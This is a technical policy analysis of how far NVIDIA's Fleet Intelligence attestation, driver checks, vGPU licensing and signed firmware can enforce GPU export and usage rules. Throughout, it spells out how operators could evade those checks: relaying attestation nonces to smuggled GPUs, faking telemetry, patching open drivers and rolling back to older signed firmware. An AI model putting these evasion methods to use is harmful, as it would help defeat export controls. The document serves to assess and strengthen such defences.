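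The telemetry can still be false after the GPU passes attestation. The GPU signs measurements of its firmware, but the power and utilisation readings reach the agent separately, through the driver and DCGM. An operator can therefore pass attestation and then report the GPU as idle while it trains a model. Passing also doesn't show that the host's kernel driver is unmodified, because the measurements describe the GPU's own firmware.

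A pass also doesn't show what job the GPU is running, because the GPU runs the same signed firmware whether it is training a language model or simulating the weather.

Finally, a pass doesn't show where the GPU is or which server contains it. NVIDIA's attestation tool can read evidence from a file, which is convenient for testing but also shows that the evidence can come from a GPU in another machine. Suppose the operator has moved the eight GPUs from Kuala Lumpur to Shenzhen and left an ordinary computer behind. The computer requests the nonce, forwards it to Shenzhen, receives the signed reports and submits them to NRAS. All eight GPUs pass because they are genuine, their firmware is correct and the nonce is fresh.

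### GPUs without signed reports

Many of the GPUs that the agent supports don't send signed reports. Fleet Intelligence can attest only Blackwell and later generations. NVIDIA's *RPM Installation* confirms that the agent runs on Hopper GPUs without attestation. Version 1.3.0 added support for Ampere and Ada Lovelace GPUs, which also predate Blackwell and run without attestation.

For an H100, everything the service receives comes from software the operator controls. An operator that sells 300 of its 1,000 H100s can still report all 1,000, giving the old serial numbers and plausible temperatures for the missing ones. An inspector would have to count the GPUs in person to detect this.

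Hopper GPUs can produce signed evidence in other settings. NVIDIA's *Introduction* to its attestation tool shows a sample record from a Hopper GPU, which includes a nonce, firmware and driver versions, the evidence itself and a certificate. The limit therefore applies to Fleet Intelligence, and NVIDIA may be able to remove it. In December 2025 an NVIDIA official told Reuters that Blackwell has more security features for attestation than earlier generations, and that the company was examining options for the older GPUs.

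The same installation guide limits attestation in Fleet Intelligence to systems that are not in confidential-computing mode, even though the signing technology came from NVIDIA's work on confidential computing. In that mode, the customer's encrypted virtual machine controls the GPU. The customer can request attestation from inside the virtual machine, but the host's agent runs outside it.

This leaves a gap for a regulator. A neocloud that offers confidential computing to hospitals or banks has a legitimate reason to run GPUs in this mode, and Fleet Intelligence then has no signed reports from those GPUs. An operator hiding something could turn the mode on and give the same reason. To close the gap, NVIDIA would have to support attestation in both modes, or the regulator would have to get reports from the virtual machines, with the customers' cooperation.

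### Who answers a timed location challenge

Attestation could help to locate a GPU if the verifier also timed the reply. The calculation is the same as for CNAS's ping, except that light in optical fibre covers only about 200,000 kilometres a second. If the signals travel by fibre, a round trip of 10 milliseconds puts the machine that answered within $200{,}000 \times 0.01 / 2$, or 1,000 kilometres. (The vacuum speed gives 1,500 kilometres, which is the safer figure if the operator might have a radio link, since radio signals travel through air faster than light does through fibre.)

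Suppose the verifier's server is in Singapore. The operator claims that the GPUs are in Kuala Lumpur, about 300 kilometres away, but has moved them to Shenzhen, about 2,600 kilometres away.

If the agent answers the challenge, the operator can run the agent on the computer in Kuala Lumpur. The reply arrives within 10 milliseconds, and the verifier correctly concludes that the machine that answered is within 1,000 kilometres of Singapore, but learns nothing about where the GPUs are. Signing the reply with a key stored on the host wouldn't help, because the operator could copy the key to the computer in Kuala Lumpur too.

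If the GPU has to sign the reply, the nonce must travel to Shenzhen and the signature back. The round trip is at least 5,200 kilometres, which takes 26 milliseconds in fibre and more than 17 even at the speed of light in a vacuum. Relays cannot shorten the distance, so to reply within 10 milliseconds the operator would have to extract the GPU's key and use it in Kuala Lumpur.

The agent has to sign the verifier's nonce and return the signature as part of the timed exchange. If it answers pings within 10 milliseconds but submits a signed report only once a day, the verifier can bound the distance to the machine that answered the pings but can't tell whether the same machine signed the report.

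A slow reply, such as a signature that takes 26 milliseconds, could come from a GPU in Shenzhen or from one in Kuala Lumpur behind a congested network. The verifier can repeat the challenge many times and keep the fastest reply. An honest operator should eventually get a fast reply through, which an operator with GPUs in Shenzhen can never do.

The GPU's signing time is a harder problem. At fibre speed, each millisecond of signing adds 100 kilometres to the distance the verifier must allow for. A GPU that needs 50 milliseconds would add 5,000 kilometres, which makes the check nearly useless for telling Malaysia from China. The verifier could subtract the 50 milliseconds, but only if the operator can't make the GPU sign faster. An operator who cut the signing time to 30 milliseconds could use the other 20 to hide another 2,000 kilometres. A location check in the GPU therefore needs signing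 that is either very quick or very predictable.

Even a well-designed check gives only a rough location. Voltgrid News reports an estimate from Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology that timing can locate a GPU to within about 20 miles (32 kilometres) at best. That is enough to tell most countries apart, but not neighbouring data centres. The check also can't show who is using the GPU. For example, a customer in China could be renting one that has never left Kuala Lumpur.

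### What is known about location in Fleet Intelligence

NVIDIA has not disclosed whether the GPU signs a timed reply in Fleet Intelligence. Its November announcement mentions verifying location but gives no method. The agent's settings include no location or latency component, and the attestation steps in NVIDIA's documentation don't include a time limit.

The best public description of the location feature is still the Reuters report from December 2025. An NVIDIA official said the software would use the delay in communicating with NVIDIA's servers to give a sense of a chip's location, about as well as other internet services can. Reuters's sources added that the feature would draw on the GPUs' confidential-computing capabilities. This could mean that the GPU signs the timed reply, or equally that NVIDIA times the agent and uses attestation separately to identify the GPU. Tom's Hardware,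 citing the Reuters report, described the timing as between customers' systems and NVIDIA's servers, and noted that NVIDIA had not formally confirmed that the software can determine location.

The comparison with other internet services probably means the reply is unsigned. Such services often estimate a user's location from the network address, so an operator could appear to be in Kuala Lumpur by routing the agent through a proxy there. Timing may not expose the proxy either. If NVIDIA measures only how quickly the connection opens, it measures the distance to the proxy. It would have to time a reply from the agent to include the rest of the route, and the operator could move the agent to Kuala Lumpur as well.

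NVIDIA's service could already time a signed check of a GPU's location, because it issues the nonce and later receives a signature over it. But a signal can travel through fibre to the farthest point on Earth, about 20,000 kilometres away, and back in about 200 milliseconds. If host software or slow signing by the GPU makes the exchange take longer than that, the timing can't rule out any location on Earth. NVIDIA has not published how long the exchange takes.

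The Center for AI Safety Action Fund, which campaigns for location checks, argues that a software update could extend existing attestation in this way without new hardware. That seems plausible for recent GPUs if they can sign quickly enough. Until NVIDIA describes its method, an auditor should assume that a location in Fleet Intelligence is that of the machine that answered.

### What silence from an agent shows

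When an agent stops sending reports, the GPU may be broken, being shipped to another country, or working normally after an administrator shut down the agent.

A report can fail to arrive for many innocent reasons. NVIDIA's *Troubleshooting* tells administrators to check firewall rules, network settings and missing software. By default, the agent attempts an export at most three times. NVIDIA's own service can also be at fault, and the list of enrolment errors includes temporary server problems.

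The pattern of missing reports can narrow down the causes. If 400 servers in one building stop reporting in the same minute, a network or power failure is more likely than theft. If one rack of the newest GPUs sends nothing for a week while the building's other servers keep reporting, someone should visit. If telemetry continues but signed reports stop, the server apparently still has power and a network connection, unless someone is forging its readings. The operator may have turned attestation off or switched to confidential-computing mode, and NVIDIA can ask the operator which it was.

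NVIDIA can detect a missing report only if it expects one from that GPU. Suppose a neocloud buys 5,000 GPUs, enrols 4,500 and sends the rest to China. If all 4,500 agents report as expected, NVIDIA can find the other 500 only by comparing enrolments with sales records, including sales through server makers and resellers. It has not said whether it will do this.

Regular reports also don't prove that nothing has happened. By default, signed reports are 24 hours apart. An operator could attest a GPU in Kuala Lumpur at noon on Monday, remove it, fly it to Shenzhen in about four hours, and install it there overnight. Meanwhile, a script in Kuala Lumpur could send fake readings every minute. At noon on Tuesday, the computer in Kuala Lumpur could forward the nonce to Shenzhen and submit a valid signature, so the agent's reports would show no gap.

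## Checks in the host's kernel driver

A check in the kernel driver is harder to avoid than one in an agent. An operator can delete the agent and keep using the GPU, but no program can use the GPU without a driver, so the operator has to find or write a replacement that does everything except the check. NVIDIA publishes its driver's source code, which makes this easier.

### What the driver does

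The driver first starts the GPU. On Hopper and Blackwell, it waits for the FSP, the GPU's main security processor, to finish its own secure boot, then specifies which firmware the FSP should verify and start, according to the Linux kernel documentation.

The driver then creates a context for each program that uses the GPU. A context is the GPU's record of one program, including its memory and the channels for its commands. For a training job, the driver might reserve 70 of an H100's 80 gigabytes and set up tables that keep other programs out of that memory. After that, the program can put most of its commands in a channel directly, so the driver doesn't handle each matrix multiplication. If the GPU hangs, the driver resets it and repeats the start-up.

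The driver used to do more of the GPU's management on the host's processor, as NVIDIA's *GSP Firmware* explains. It now mostly passes on requests for the tasks the GSP has taken over.

A driver with the 30-day rule could refuse to start the GPU after day 30, or refuse to create new contexts. Refusing new contexts wouldn't stop a job that began on day 29, since a training job can stay in one context for weeks. To stop that job, the driver would also have to close existing contexts or reset the GPU, and an honest operator whose approval arrived late would lose any unsaved work.

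### Modified and replacement drivers

NVIDIA first released its kernel modules as open source in May 2022, starting with data-centre GPUs. Users can choose the MIT or GPL licence, and both let anyone modify the code and share the result. An operator who removed a check might break a law or a sales contract, but not the software licence. NVIDIA's installer also has an option to leave out the prebuilt kernel modules, for users who want to build their own.

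People already modify the source code of NVIDIA's open kernel driver for ordinary reasons. For example, solbjorn published *NVIDIA Linux Open GPU Kernel Module Source*, an altered version of release 530.41.03, because the original wouldn't build properly on a custom Linux kernel. NVIDIA could make a check harder to remove by scattering it through the driver, but an operator could look for it by comparing the source code from before and after NVIDIA added it.

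Operators could also use the Linux developers' own drivers. Nouveau has long supported Hopper and Blackwell GPUs through the GSP, according to AI-Radar's *NVIDIA*. Its successor, Nova, is still in development but progressed quickly in 2026. In August, 快科技's *开源GPU驱动再进一步！英伟达Nova大幅更新* (2026), a Chinese news item, reported that Nova's code for Hopper and Blackwell had landed. Maldonado (2026), in *NVIDIA sube su vGPU a Nova*, expected part of Nova's support for sharing a GPU among virtual machines in Linux 7.5 and the rest no earlier than 7.6. Some servers already have Nova's core module, and NVIDIA lists a known issue in which the module prevents one of NVIDIA's services from starting on Ubuntu 26.04.

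Nova isn't fully independent of NVIDIA. NVIDIA employs John Hubbard, who presented the driver with Danilo Krummrich at a Linux conference in October. But *Nova* (Krummrich and Hubbard, 2026) stresses that all development happens "upstream", in the public Linux kernel project. If NVIDIA's engineers contributed a licence check, other developers could object to it, and an operator could still delete it from their own copy of the driver.

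Nouveau and Nova are weaker evidence about AI training, because NVIDIA's CUDA libraries are written for NVIDIA's own kernel modules. CUDA was on the agenda of the Linux Plumbers Conference's *Nova GPU Workshop*, which covered plans for 2026. For now, an operator with ten thousand H100s would probably find it much easier to modify NVIDIA's driver than to switch to Nova.

Linuxiac's *Unofficial NVIDIA Linux Kernel Driver Emerges with CUDA Support* (2026) describes a newer project, nvdriver, which runs existing CUDA programs without changes. Outside developers wrote this experimental replacement for NVIDIA's core kernel module with the help of AI. They report that they have removed several restrictions that NVIDIA's software imposes, including some on virtualisation.

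The developers have tested nvdriver most on the Tesla V100, which predates the GSP, so nvdriver isn't yet good evidence about an H100. But it does give some operators an honest reason to replace the driver. The headline of *New open-source Linux Nvidia GPU driver unlocks hidden performance and features* (Ferreira, 2026) reports 26% more memory bandwidth on the V100. If such drivers become popular, a regulator who finds one on a server will have trouble telling whether the operator wanted to evade the checks or get a faster GPU.

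On recent GPUs, even these independent drivers need firmware with NVIDIA's signature, so replacing the driver doesn't remove a check in the firmware.

### NVIDIA's vGPU licences

NVIDIA already sells software, called vGPU, that slows down when it has no licence. It divides a physical GPU into several virtual ones and assigns them to different virtual machines. A hospital could use it to run many doctors' desktops on one server, and a cloud company could rent out part of an H100.

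NVIDIA's *Virtual GPU Client Licensing User Guide* describes how a virtual machine gets its licence. An administrator copies a small token file into the virtual machine. When the virtual machine starts, a service inside it contacts a licence server and borrows a licence from the pool the customer bought. The virtual machine keeps the licence until it shuts down. Customers can use a licence server in NVIDIA's cloud or run their own.

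Without a licence, the virtual GPU works normally at first. What happens later depends on the product. The limits for AI computing come from NVIDIA's *Licensing*:

| Situation | Time at full capability | What happens next |
|---|---|---|
| Graphics product, no licence | 20 minutes | At most 15 frames a second, and slower CUDA programs; after 24 hours, 3 frames a second and CUDA stops working |
| AI computing, no licence | 20 minutes | Computing performance drops to an idle level |
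| AI computing, contact with the licence server lost | 7 days by default | Performance starts to degrade |

The service that requests the licence runs inside the virtual machine, where the customer's administrator also reads the licence status. At least part of the check therefore runs on a system the customer administers. NVIDIA describes the slowdown as enforcement "through software" but does not specify which component causes it.

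For some uses, NVIDIA enforces the licence only through the contract. For example, a customer who gives a virtual machine a whole GPU for ordinary office programs needs a licence, but NVIDIA's monitoring tool shows the product as licensed even if the virtual machine has never borrowed one. One product for shared desktops requires a licence for every simultaneous user, but the software enforces only one of them, and NVIDIA relies on the contract for the rest.

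This makes sense if the typical customer is a company that intends to pay, wants NVIDIA's support and would hate to fail an audit. The software reminds such a customer to buy enough licences. The generous time limits also protect honest customers from faults, since a broken licence server would otherwise stop a hospital's desktops within minutes. NVIDIA designed for customers that O'Gara and colleagues would call minimally adversarial. A smuggler would try much harder to remove the check.

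A regulator could still reuse parts of this system. With a seven-day grace period, for example, a GPU under the 30-day rule could run for at most 37 days after its last approval, which seems a reasonable allowance for network faults. But two features would have to change. The 20 minutes start when the virtual machine boots and loads the driver, whereas a 30-day count has to continue across restarts. The licences also come from a shared pool, so 100 of them can serve any 100 virtual machines that reach the server. A usage licence has to be tied to one GPU, or a smuggled GPU could use a licence meant for another.

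A driver check also works well when a server runs virtual machines, because the host has one driver and each virtual machine has another. Rust for Linux's *Nova GPU Driver* describes this arrangement for Nova, in which the host's driver instructs the GPU's firmware to create virtual GPUs and each virtual machine can run its own copy of the driver on one of them. A tenant who rents a virtual machine can modify only the copy inside it. If a cloud company has to cut off a tenant after 30 days, it can do so in the host's driver and the tenant can't undo it, though the same check does nothing against the cloud company itself.

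### Matching versions and signed drivers

One argument for driver checks is that NVIDIA requires the firmware and driver to come from the same release. If NVIDIA adds the 30-day rule to the driver in release 600, an operator who wants that release's firmware, perhaps because it fixes a security hole, can't avoid the rule by keeping the release 595 driver.

This excludes old drivers, but not modified new ones. The operator can download the source code of the release 600 driver, delete the rule and build the rest. The modified driver sends the firmware the same requests as the original. NVIDIA's signature protects the firmware from changes, but the GPU doesn't check the driver for a signature.

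NVIDIA couldn't stop operators from replacing the official driver just by making the GPU require a signed one. The GPU receives messages from the host but can't inspect the code that produced them, so an operator could send it a signed copy of the official driver while running another. Hiding a secret key in the official driver wouldn't help for long either, because an administrator could copy the key from the host's memory.

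The GPU would need evidence from a part of the host that the operator can't rewrite, such as a signed measurement from the host's processor. Its firmware could then keep the GPU from working unless the measurement matched an approved driver. This might well stop an operator who has only administrator rights, but the firmware would then be doing the enforcement. Someone would also have to approve a driver build for every Linux kernel version that operators use, and people like solbjorn could no longer build their own.

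The other defence is to have the host refuse unsigned drivers. How much this helps depends on who holds the signing keys. On an ordinary server, the company behind the Linux distribution signs the drivers it ships, but the administrator can add a key. Honest administrators need this option to load drivers they build themselves, which no one else has signed.

| Arrangement | Who can sign a driver | What the operator can still do |
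|---|---|---|
| Driver and firmware from the same release | The GPU doesn't ask for a signature | Modify the driver from that release |
| Ordinary server that requires signed drivers | The Linux distributor and the operator | Sign a modified driver |
| Server locked to outside keys | The server's maker or a regulator | Move the GPU to another server |
| GPU firmware that demands proof of an approved driver | NVIDIA or a regulator | Look for a flaw in the firmware or the proof |

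Large cloud companies often design their own servers, so the server's maker and its operator may be the same company. A regulator relying on locked servers would have to make sure that someone other than the operator held the keys.

### The driver as courier

A driver can also support a check that doesn't rely on the driver being trustworthy. It can pass signed files to hardware that accepts or rejects them. Intel built a commercial system like this, called Intel On Demand, for its Xeon server processors. Customers could pay to activate features that were already in a processor they owned. Thomas-Krenn's *Intel On Demand* lists the features, including a security technology for protecting data in use and accelerators for data analysis.

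In February 2022, the Intel engineer David Box submitted a driver for this system to the Linux kernel. It gives programs on the host a set of files to write to and read from, and activation takes four steps, as Box (2022), in *Intel Software Defined Silicon*, and the later code describe:

1. A program writes a key certificate to one of the files. The driver passes it to the processor, which stores it in its own internal memory.
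2. The program writes the licence for a feature, which Intel calls a capability activation payload. The driver passes this on too.
3. The processor uses the stored certificate to authenticate the licence. If the licence is valid, the processor changes its configuration, and the feature becomes available after the server has been off and on again.
4. The program can read back a "state certificate", which the Linux kernel documentation describes as information about the licences currently on the processor.

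The processor, not the operating system, makes the decision in the third step. Box states that the driver forwards requests to the hardware, which authenticates the files and enables the features. Intel refers to "On Demand hardware/firmware", so firmware inside the processor, rather than fixed circuits, may do some of this work.

An operator who modifies Intel's driver therefore gains very little, because the feature stays off unless the processor receives a valid licence. To forge one, the operator would need Intel's signing key or a flaw in the processor's verification.

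Information leaving the processor needs more protection than information entering it. Phoronix's *Intel On Demand Driver Ready To Activate Your Licensed CPU Features* reported that Linux 6.2 added support for reading "meter certificates", so that Intel could charge customers by consumption. These certificates record how much a customer has used the activated features. The processor needs to sign them because they pass through a driver that the customer controls. Even then, the customer can withhold a certificate that shows high usage.

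On Demand was also simpler than a usage licence because a one-time activation turns on something extra and never has to turn it off. A GPU under the 30-day rule has to stop, so the hardware also has to keep the count and store a record of past approvals. The courier design still suits this rule because the operator wants each approval to arrive.

When NVIDIA's driver starts a Hopper or Blackwell GPU, it already passes information to the FSP, including a hash of the firmware, a signature and the public key for verifying that signature. A modified driver could send a different key along with firmware signed to match, so the FSP presumably compares the key with a value stored in the chip before using it.

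The FSP can also receive requests to read or change settings, such as confidential-computing mode, without a firmware update. NVIDIA could probably deliver a usage licence in a similar message, but it would have to write firmware to verify the licence and count usage.

If the GPU itself made the decision, nobody would have to approve or lock the driver. NVIDIA could keep publishing the driver's source code, and operators could read what the driver passes to the GPU. Linux developers accepted an Intel driver into version 5.18 even though its purpose was to activate paid features, so they might also accept code that delivers usage licences. Nova, or a driver written by the operator, could then deliver the same licences as NVIDIA's own driver.

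## Checks in firmware signed by the maker

An operator can delete the 30-day rule from a driver but not from the GPU's firmware, because the GPU runs only firmware signed by NVIDIA. However, the host supplies much of that firmware each time the GPU starts, so the operator may be able to choose among the versions NVIDIA has signed. All the firmware's messages to the outside world also go through machines the operator controls.

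### How a Hopper or Blackwell GPU starts

NVIDIA has not published a full account of how its GPUs start. The steps below combine the Linux kernel documentation, the work of Gu and colleagues on an H100, and answers from an NVIDIA engineer in a forum thread, *Are the On-Die Root of Trust and SEC2 security microcontroller physically the same thing?*

1. The board gets power. Some boards have a separate security chip, the CEC, which starts first. It verifies the signature on the boot firmware in the board's flash memory before it lets the GPU start.
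2. Inside the GPU, the FSP starts from read-only memory. It verifies its own firmware a second time and runs it. The host takes no part in this.
3. The host's driver waits until the FSP is ready. It then puts two pieces of runtime firmware into ordinary host memory: a small loader and the main program for the GSP.
4. The driver sends the FSP a message with the loader's address in memory, its hash, its signature, and the public key for verifying that signature.
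5. The FSP copies the loader into the GPU, verifies it and starts it.
6. The loader copies the main program into the GPU's memory, verifies it and starts it on the GSP.
7. The GSP opens a channel to the driver, and programs can begin to use the GPU.

The operator can disrupt any step from the third onwards, for instance by supplying a corrupted file. But then the GPU doesn't start, so the operator gains nothing.

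In the order that Gu and colleagues describe, the GPU copies each piece of firmware out of host memory before verifying it, so it runs exactly the code it has verified. If the FSP instead verified the loader in host memory and copied it afterwards, the operator, who controls that memory, could swap in a modified loader between the two steps.

NVIDIA hasn't disclosed several details, including how the FSP recognises NVIDIA's genuine public key and where SEC2, the other security processor, gets its firmware. The NVIDIA engineer says the GSP starts SEC2 but gives no more detail. When a forum user asked how SEC2 works, the reply in *About CE and SEC2* was that NVIDIA doesn't document it further. Public sources also disagree on what FMC, the loader's name, stands for. Gu and colleagues expand it as "first mutable code", meaning the first code that NVIDIA can still change after manufacture, while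 the kernel developers use "Falcon Microcontroller".

On Ampere GPUs, the host's driver handles more of the startup process. According to the Linux kernel documentation, the driver loads a program called Booter onto the SEC2 processor, where code in read-only memory verifies Booter's signature. Booter then verifies and starts the GSP's firmware. The driver decides when each step happens, but the GSP won't run if the driver skips a signature check.

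Older GPUs also have fewer protections. NVIDIA writes in an article on confidential computing that its data-centre GPUs have had authenticated start-up firmware since the V100, from 2017. The Turing and Ampere generations added encrypted firmware, a way to revoke firmware, and countermeasures against attacks that disturb the chip while it runs. Hopper added the root of trust inside the GPU.

*One Glitch to Rule Them All* (2021), a security study of AMD's server processors, describes the AMD Secure Processor, a small Arm core that starts from read-only memory. It loads AMD's signed firmware from a flash chip that also contains the server's start-up firmware. An operator can rewrite that chip but can't produce AMD's signature, much as with NVIDIA's boot firmware. The study covers AMD's CPUs, and the company's AI accelerators may work differently.

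### Boot firmware and runtime firmware

NVIDIA signs both the boot firmware and the runtime firmware, but they reach the GPU by different routes:

| | Boot firmware | Runtime firmware |
|---|---|---|
| Location | Flash memory on the GPU board | The host's disk |
| Source of updates | NVIDIA, sometimes through the server's vendor | NVIDIA, as part of each driver release |
| How the operator changes it | Run an updater, then restart the server or cut its power | Install another driver release |
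| What a check there could do | Refuse to start the GPU | Count use and stop the GPU during a job |

Size may be one reason for the split. The H100 NVL, a plug-in card version of the H100, has one megabyte of flash memory for its VBIOS, according to NVIDIA's product brief (2024). Phoronix reported that the GSP firmware NVIDIA published for Linux developers totaled 62 megabytes for several GPU generations.

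Boot firmware is more trouble to update. For servers in NVIDIA's DGX H100 line, NVIDIA's *About Firmware Updates* tells operators to power-cycle the system after updating the GPUs. After updating the separate security chip, they have to cut power to the whole server, for example by unplugging every power supply. Dell's *PowerEdge* describes an update to this chip that fails if the host's secure boot is on, because Linux then blocks the updater's direct access to the hardware. Dell's solution is to turn secure boot off. A regulator who wanted to keep the host's secure boot on and add a check to the GPU's boot firmware would need another way to install the check.

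Runtime firmware is better suited to counting days or usage, because it manages the GPU for as long as a job runs. Boot firmware could ensure that this counting happens. For example, the FSP could block any runtime firmware that lacks the 30-day rule, and the runtime firmware could then count the days and stop the GPU.

Without help from boot firmware, a check in runtime firmware could have a gap on Hopper GPUs, because a driver setting can turn the GSP firmware off. In the NVIDIA forum thread *rpcRmApiFree_GSP*, Tianxiang reported that the setting had no effect and was told that it works only with NVIDIA's closed driver. Hopper GPUs still run with that driver, so the owner of an H100 may be able to avoid the GSP firmware and any check in it.

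### Choosing an older version

An operator can install an older release of NVIDIA's driver package, including its runtime firmware, in minutes. Gu and colleagues ran releases 550.54.15 and 570.86.15 on the same H100 server to compare two software set-ups.

Suppose NVIDIA adds the 30-day rule to the runtime firmware in release 600. An operator who wants to avoid the rule can reinstall release 595, including its libraries, kernel driver and firmware. Every signature is still valid, and the operator doesn't have to modify anything.

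Rollback protection is meant to prevent this. For example, release 595 might have version number 12 and release 600 version number 13. The GPU accepts both while its recorded minimum is 12. Once someone raises the minimum to 13, release 595 no longer starts, even though its signature is valid. The operator can't edit the version number in release 595, because that would invalidate the signature.

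If each increase in the minimum burns one fuse, a GPU with 64 spare fuses allows 64 increases. Petrie guesses that AI chips have tens or hundreds of spare fuses. NVIDIA would therefore probably give many releases the same number and raise it only when an older version has a serious flaw or lacks an important check.

Key revocation works on a larger scale. NVIDIA can sign new firmware with a new key and make the chip reject the old one, so everything signed with the old key stops working at once. Revocation would also help if somebody stole a signing key.

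The main public evidence that the H100 has these protections is a statement in NVIDIA's product brief, which Petrie quotes, that the H100 NVL uses the CEC for secure boot, with "code authentication, rollback protection and key revocation". The CEC authenticates the contents of the GPU's firmware memory before it lets the GPU start from them. Petrie reasons that rollback protection needs secure memory to store the minimum firmware version, so the H100 probably has the hardware that a licence check in firmware requires. NVIDIA doesn't state in the brief how much of that memory is free.

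This statement is good evidence about boot firmware, since that is what the CEC verifies, but it doesn't mention the runtime firmware that the host's driver supplies later. NVIDIA's aim of resisting rollback attacks in confidential computing doesn't show that the GPU rejects old runtime firmware, because a hospital that rents a GPU can protect its data without that, by checking the firmware version through attestation and withholding the data if the version is old. A governance check needs the GPU itself to reject old firmware, because the operator has no reason to withhold anything.

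NVIDIA has not disclosed whether an H100 can reject old runtime firmware. The FSP already verifies the loader, so NVIDIA might be able to add a version comparison to that step by updating the boot firmware. Until NVIDIA publishes more, a regulator should assume that an operator may be able to return to an older release.

Operators also have honest reasons to want older firmware. NVIDIA's *Secure AI Compatibility Matrix* warns that version 1.6.0 of the firmware for its eight-GPU Hopper boards could make a GPU disappear from the host during start-up in one confidential-computing mode, and recommends version 1.7.0. An operator whose update introduced such a fault would want the old version back. The same page states that, for confidential computing, returning from version 1.8.0 or later to 1.7.1 or earlier is "not supported". That could mean the GPU rejects the older firmware, or only that NVIDIA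 won't help a customer who installs it. NVIDIA's *DGX H100/H200 Firmware Update Guide* has a page on forcing a firmware downgrade, so at least some parts of those servers probably accept older versions.

### GPUs that never receive the check

A GPU that runs release 595 doesn't change when NVIDIA publishes release 600. Its minimum is still 12, and it will keep working without the 30-day rule for as long as the hardware lasts.

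Owners of H100s have run old boot firmware without noticing. In the forum thread *Firmware update on H100 GPU*, one found that a GPU had version 96.00.30 when NVIDIA's guide to confidential computing required at least 96.00.68. Another had the same problem and got the newer version from their vendor. They apparently discovered that their firmware was old only because they wanted to use a feature that needed an update. By comparison, NVIDIA's *DGX H100/H200 System Firmware Update Guide Version 26.07.2* lists 96.00.DA for the H100. (The version numbers appear to be hexadecimal, so DA comes after 68.)

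Runtime firmware should spread faster, because operators install it whenever they update the driver. An operator who wants the features of release 600 also gets the 30-day rule. But a company that trains models on its own H100s could probably stay on release 595 for years. It would miss security fixes and new features, and might eventually be unable to run new AI software with its old driver, though a smuggler may accept those drawbacks.

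Petrie's proposal to raise the minimum firmware version in the factory would close this gap for new GPUs, because their owners would have no permitted older version to go back to. GPUs already in use would get the higher minimum only if their owners installed an update. A government might order them to do so, but an owner who ignored the order would still have a working GPU.

This weakens one of firmware's main attractions, which is speed. Petrie estimates that a firmware licence check would take about three months to build as a proof of concept and six months as a more robust version. *Technical Options for Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (Petrie and Aarne, 2025) estimates that new hardware would take 3.7 to 7.9 years to displace unprotected chips in the most advanced AI work, made up of one to four years to change the chip designs and another 2.7 to 3.9 years for the older generation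 to become obsolete.

Putting the checks in firmware avoids redesigning the GPU. It also avoids waiting for existing GPUs to be replaced, but only where owners install the new firmware. Existing GPUs that nobody updates could remain useful for advanced AI for roughly another three or four years.

### What happened to Nouveau

The history of Nouveau, the Linux developers' driver for NVIDIA GPUs, shows what someone can do with full control of the host but without NVIDIA's signature. A graphics card normally starts at a low clock speed, and software raises the speed when there is work to do, which Linux developers call reclocking. Nouveau could reclock older cards without NVIDIA's help.

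NVIDIA began requiring signed firmware in 2014, with the second group of Maxwell cards, according to *nouveau*, a talk by Airlie, an engineer at the software company Red Hat. From then on, the small processor that manages power needed signed firmware, and NVIDIA didn't give the open-source driver Nouveau a version that could change clock speeds. Herbst (2016), a Nouveau developer, listed fan control as missing on the same cards because it also needed signed firmware.

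In 2016, NVIDIA released some signed firmware for its next generation, Pascal. This let Nouveau work towards 3D graphics on the new cards, but only at their boot clock speeds, which Phoronix's *NVIDIA Provides A Surprise For Pascal GPU Owners Wanting Open-Source* described as usually very low. A year later, Phoronix's *Nouveau Re-Clocked With DRM-Next Linux 4.12 + Mesa 17.2-dev* called Nouveau's performance on Pascal cards abysmal. It recommended older cards to anyone who cared about clock speeds, and named the GTX 750 as the last that didn't require signed firmware.

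| GPU generation | Launched | Signed firmware required | Could Nouveau raise clock speeds? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kepler and the first Maxwell cards | 2012–2014 | No | Yes, on most cards, though users had to do it manually |
| Later Maxwell cards, Pascal and Volta | 2014–2017 | Yes | No |
| Turing and later | From 2018 | Yes | Only with NVIDIA's GSP firmware |

The situation improved when NVIDIA supplied more firmware. It introduced GSP firmware with driver release 515 in 2022, at first only for data-centre GPUs. Around the end of 2023, it added GSP firmware for Turing and later GPUs to the public collection that Linux distributions use. Nouveau could then load this firmware, which manages the GPU, including its clock speeds. This didn't help the generations from the later Maxwell cards to Volta, which don't have a suitable GSP.

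Nouveau's developers had complete control of their own computers and about nine years between the first signed firmware and the GSP release, but they still ended up depending on NVIDIA. This is fairly good evidence that administrator rights alone don't let someone replace signed firmware.

But Nouveau's developers weren't trying to break NVIDIA's security as hard as a smuggler might. They needed a solution that the Linux project could legally distribute, so a stolen key would have been of little use to them. Most people who wanted full speed could instead install NVIDIA's own driver, which could raise the clock speeds of the same cards. Suitable signed firmware must therefore have existed, and part of Nouveau's problem may have been a lack of documentation and of permission to distribute the firmware.

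Nouveau's developers had no signed firmware that they could use to raise clock speeds. An operator who wants to avoid the 30-day rule would be in a better position, because they already have release 595, which is signed, runs the GPU at full speed and doesn't contain the rule. Nouveau's experience is therefore much stronger evidence that signing stops operators from using modified firmware than that it stops them from using old firmware.

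### Settings that the host can change

A signature protects a check's code, but not the hardware settings that the code controls. The firmware changes those settings by writing to registers, small storage locations whose values set things like clock speeds. If the firmware slows the GPU on day 31 and the host can write to the same register, a modified driver can speed it up again.

Gu and colleagues report that outside confidential-computing mode, the host's administrators can freely read and change the GPU's control registers and memory. The researchers tried to read about 4.2 million register addresses on an H100. In ordinary mode, 8% returned a nonzero value and 80% returned an error. In confidential-computing mode, a firewall hides most registers, and 99.8% returned zero. NVIDIA hasn't published what most of the registers do, and the scan tested only reading, so it doesn't show which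 settings a modified driver could change.

NVIDIA can reserve at least some controls for signed firmware. Nouveau's difficulty with clock speeds suggests that the host couldn't set them directly on the newer cards. On Ampere cards, according to the kernel documentation, only the most trusted signed code can set up one protected region of memory. A firmware check would need similar protection for the controls it uses to slow or stop the GPU.

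### What firmware still needs from the host

Even if the operator can't change or avoid the firmware, the GPU is a component in the operator's server and depends on it in several ways:

| What the firmware needs | What the operator can do | What the firmware can do in response |
|---|---|---|
| Power | Switch the server off | Nothing until the power returns |
| A network connection | Block reports and approvals | Stop the GPU after a deadline |
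| Messages from the driver | Drop, repeat or reorder them | Reject any that are out of sequence |
| The current time | Set the host's clock back | Get a signed time from outside |
| A record of past approvals | Restore an old copy of the board's flash memory | Keep the record in fuses, or ask for a new approval at every start |

Nertney and Mandakolathur acknowledge that software can't prevent a hostile host from cutting the network connection or the GPU's power. The board's security chip can produce signed reports about itself and the flash memory without using the main operating system, but these reports would normally travel out through the server's management controller, which the operator also controls.

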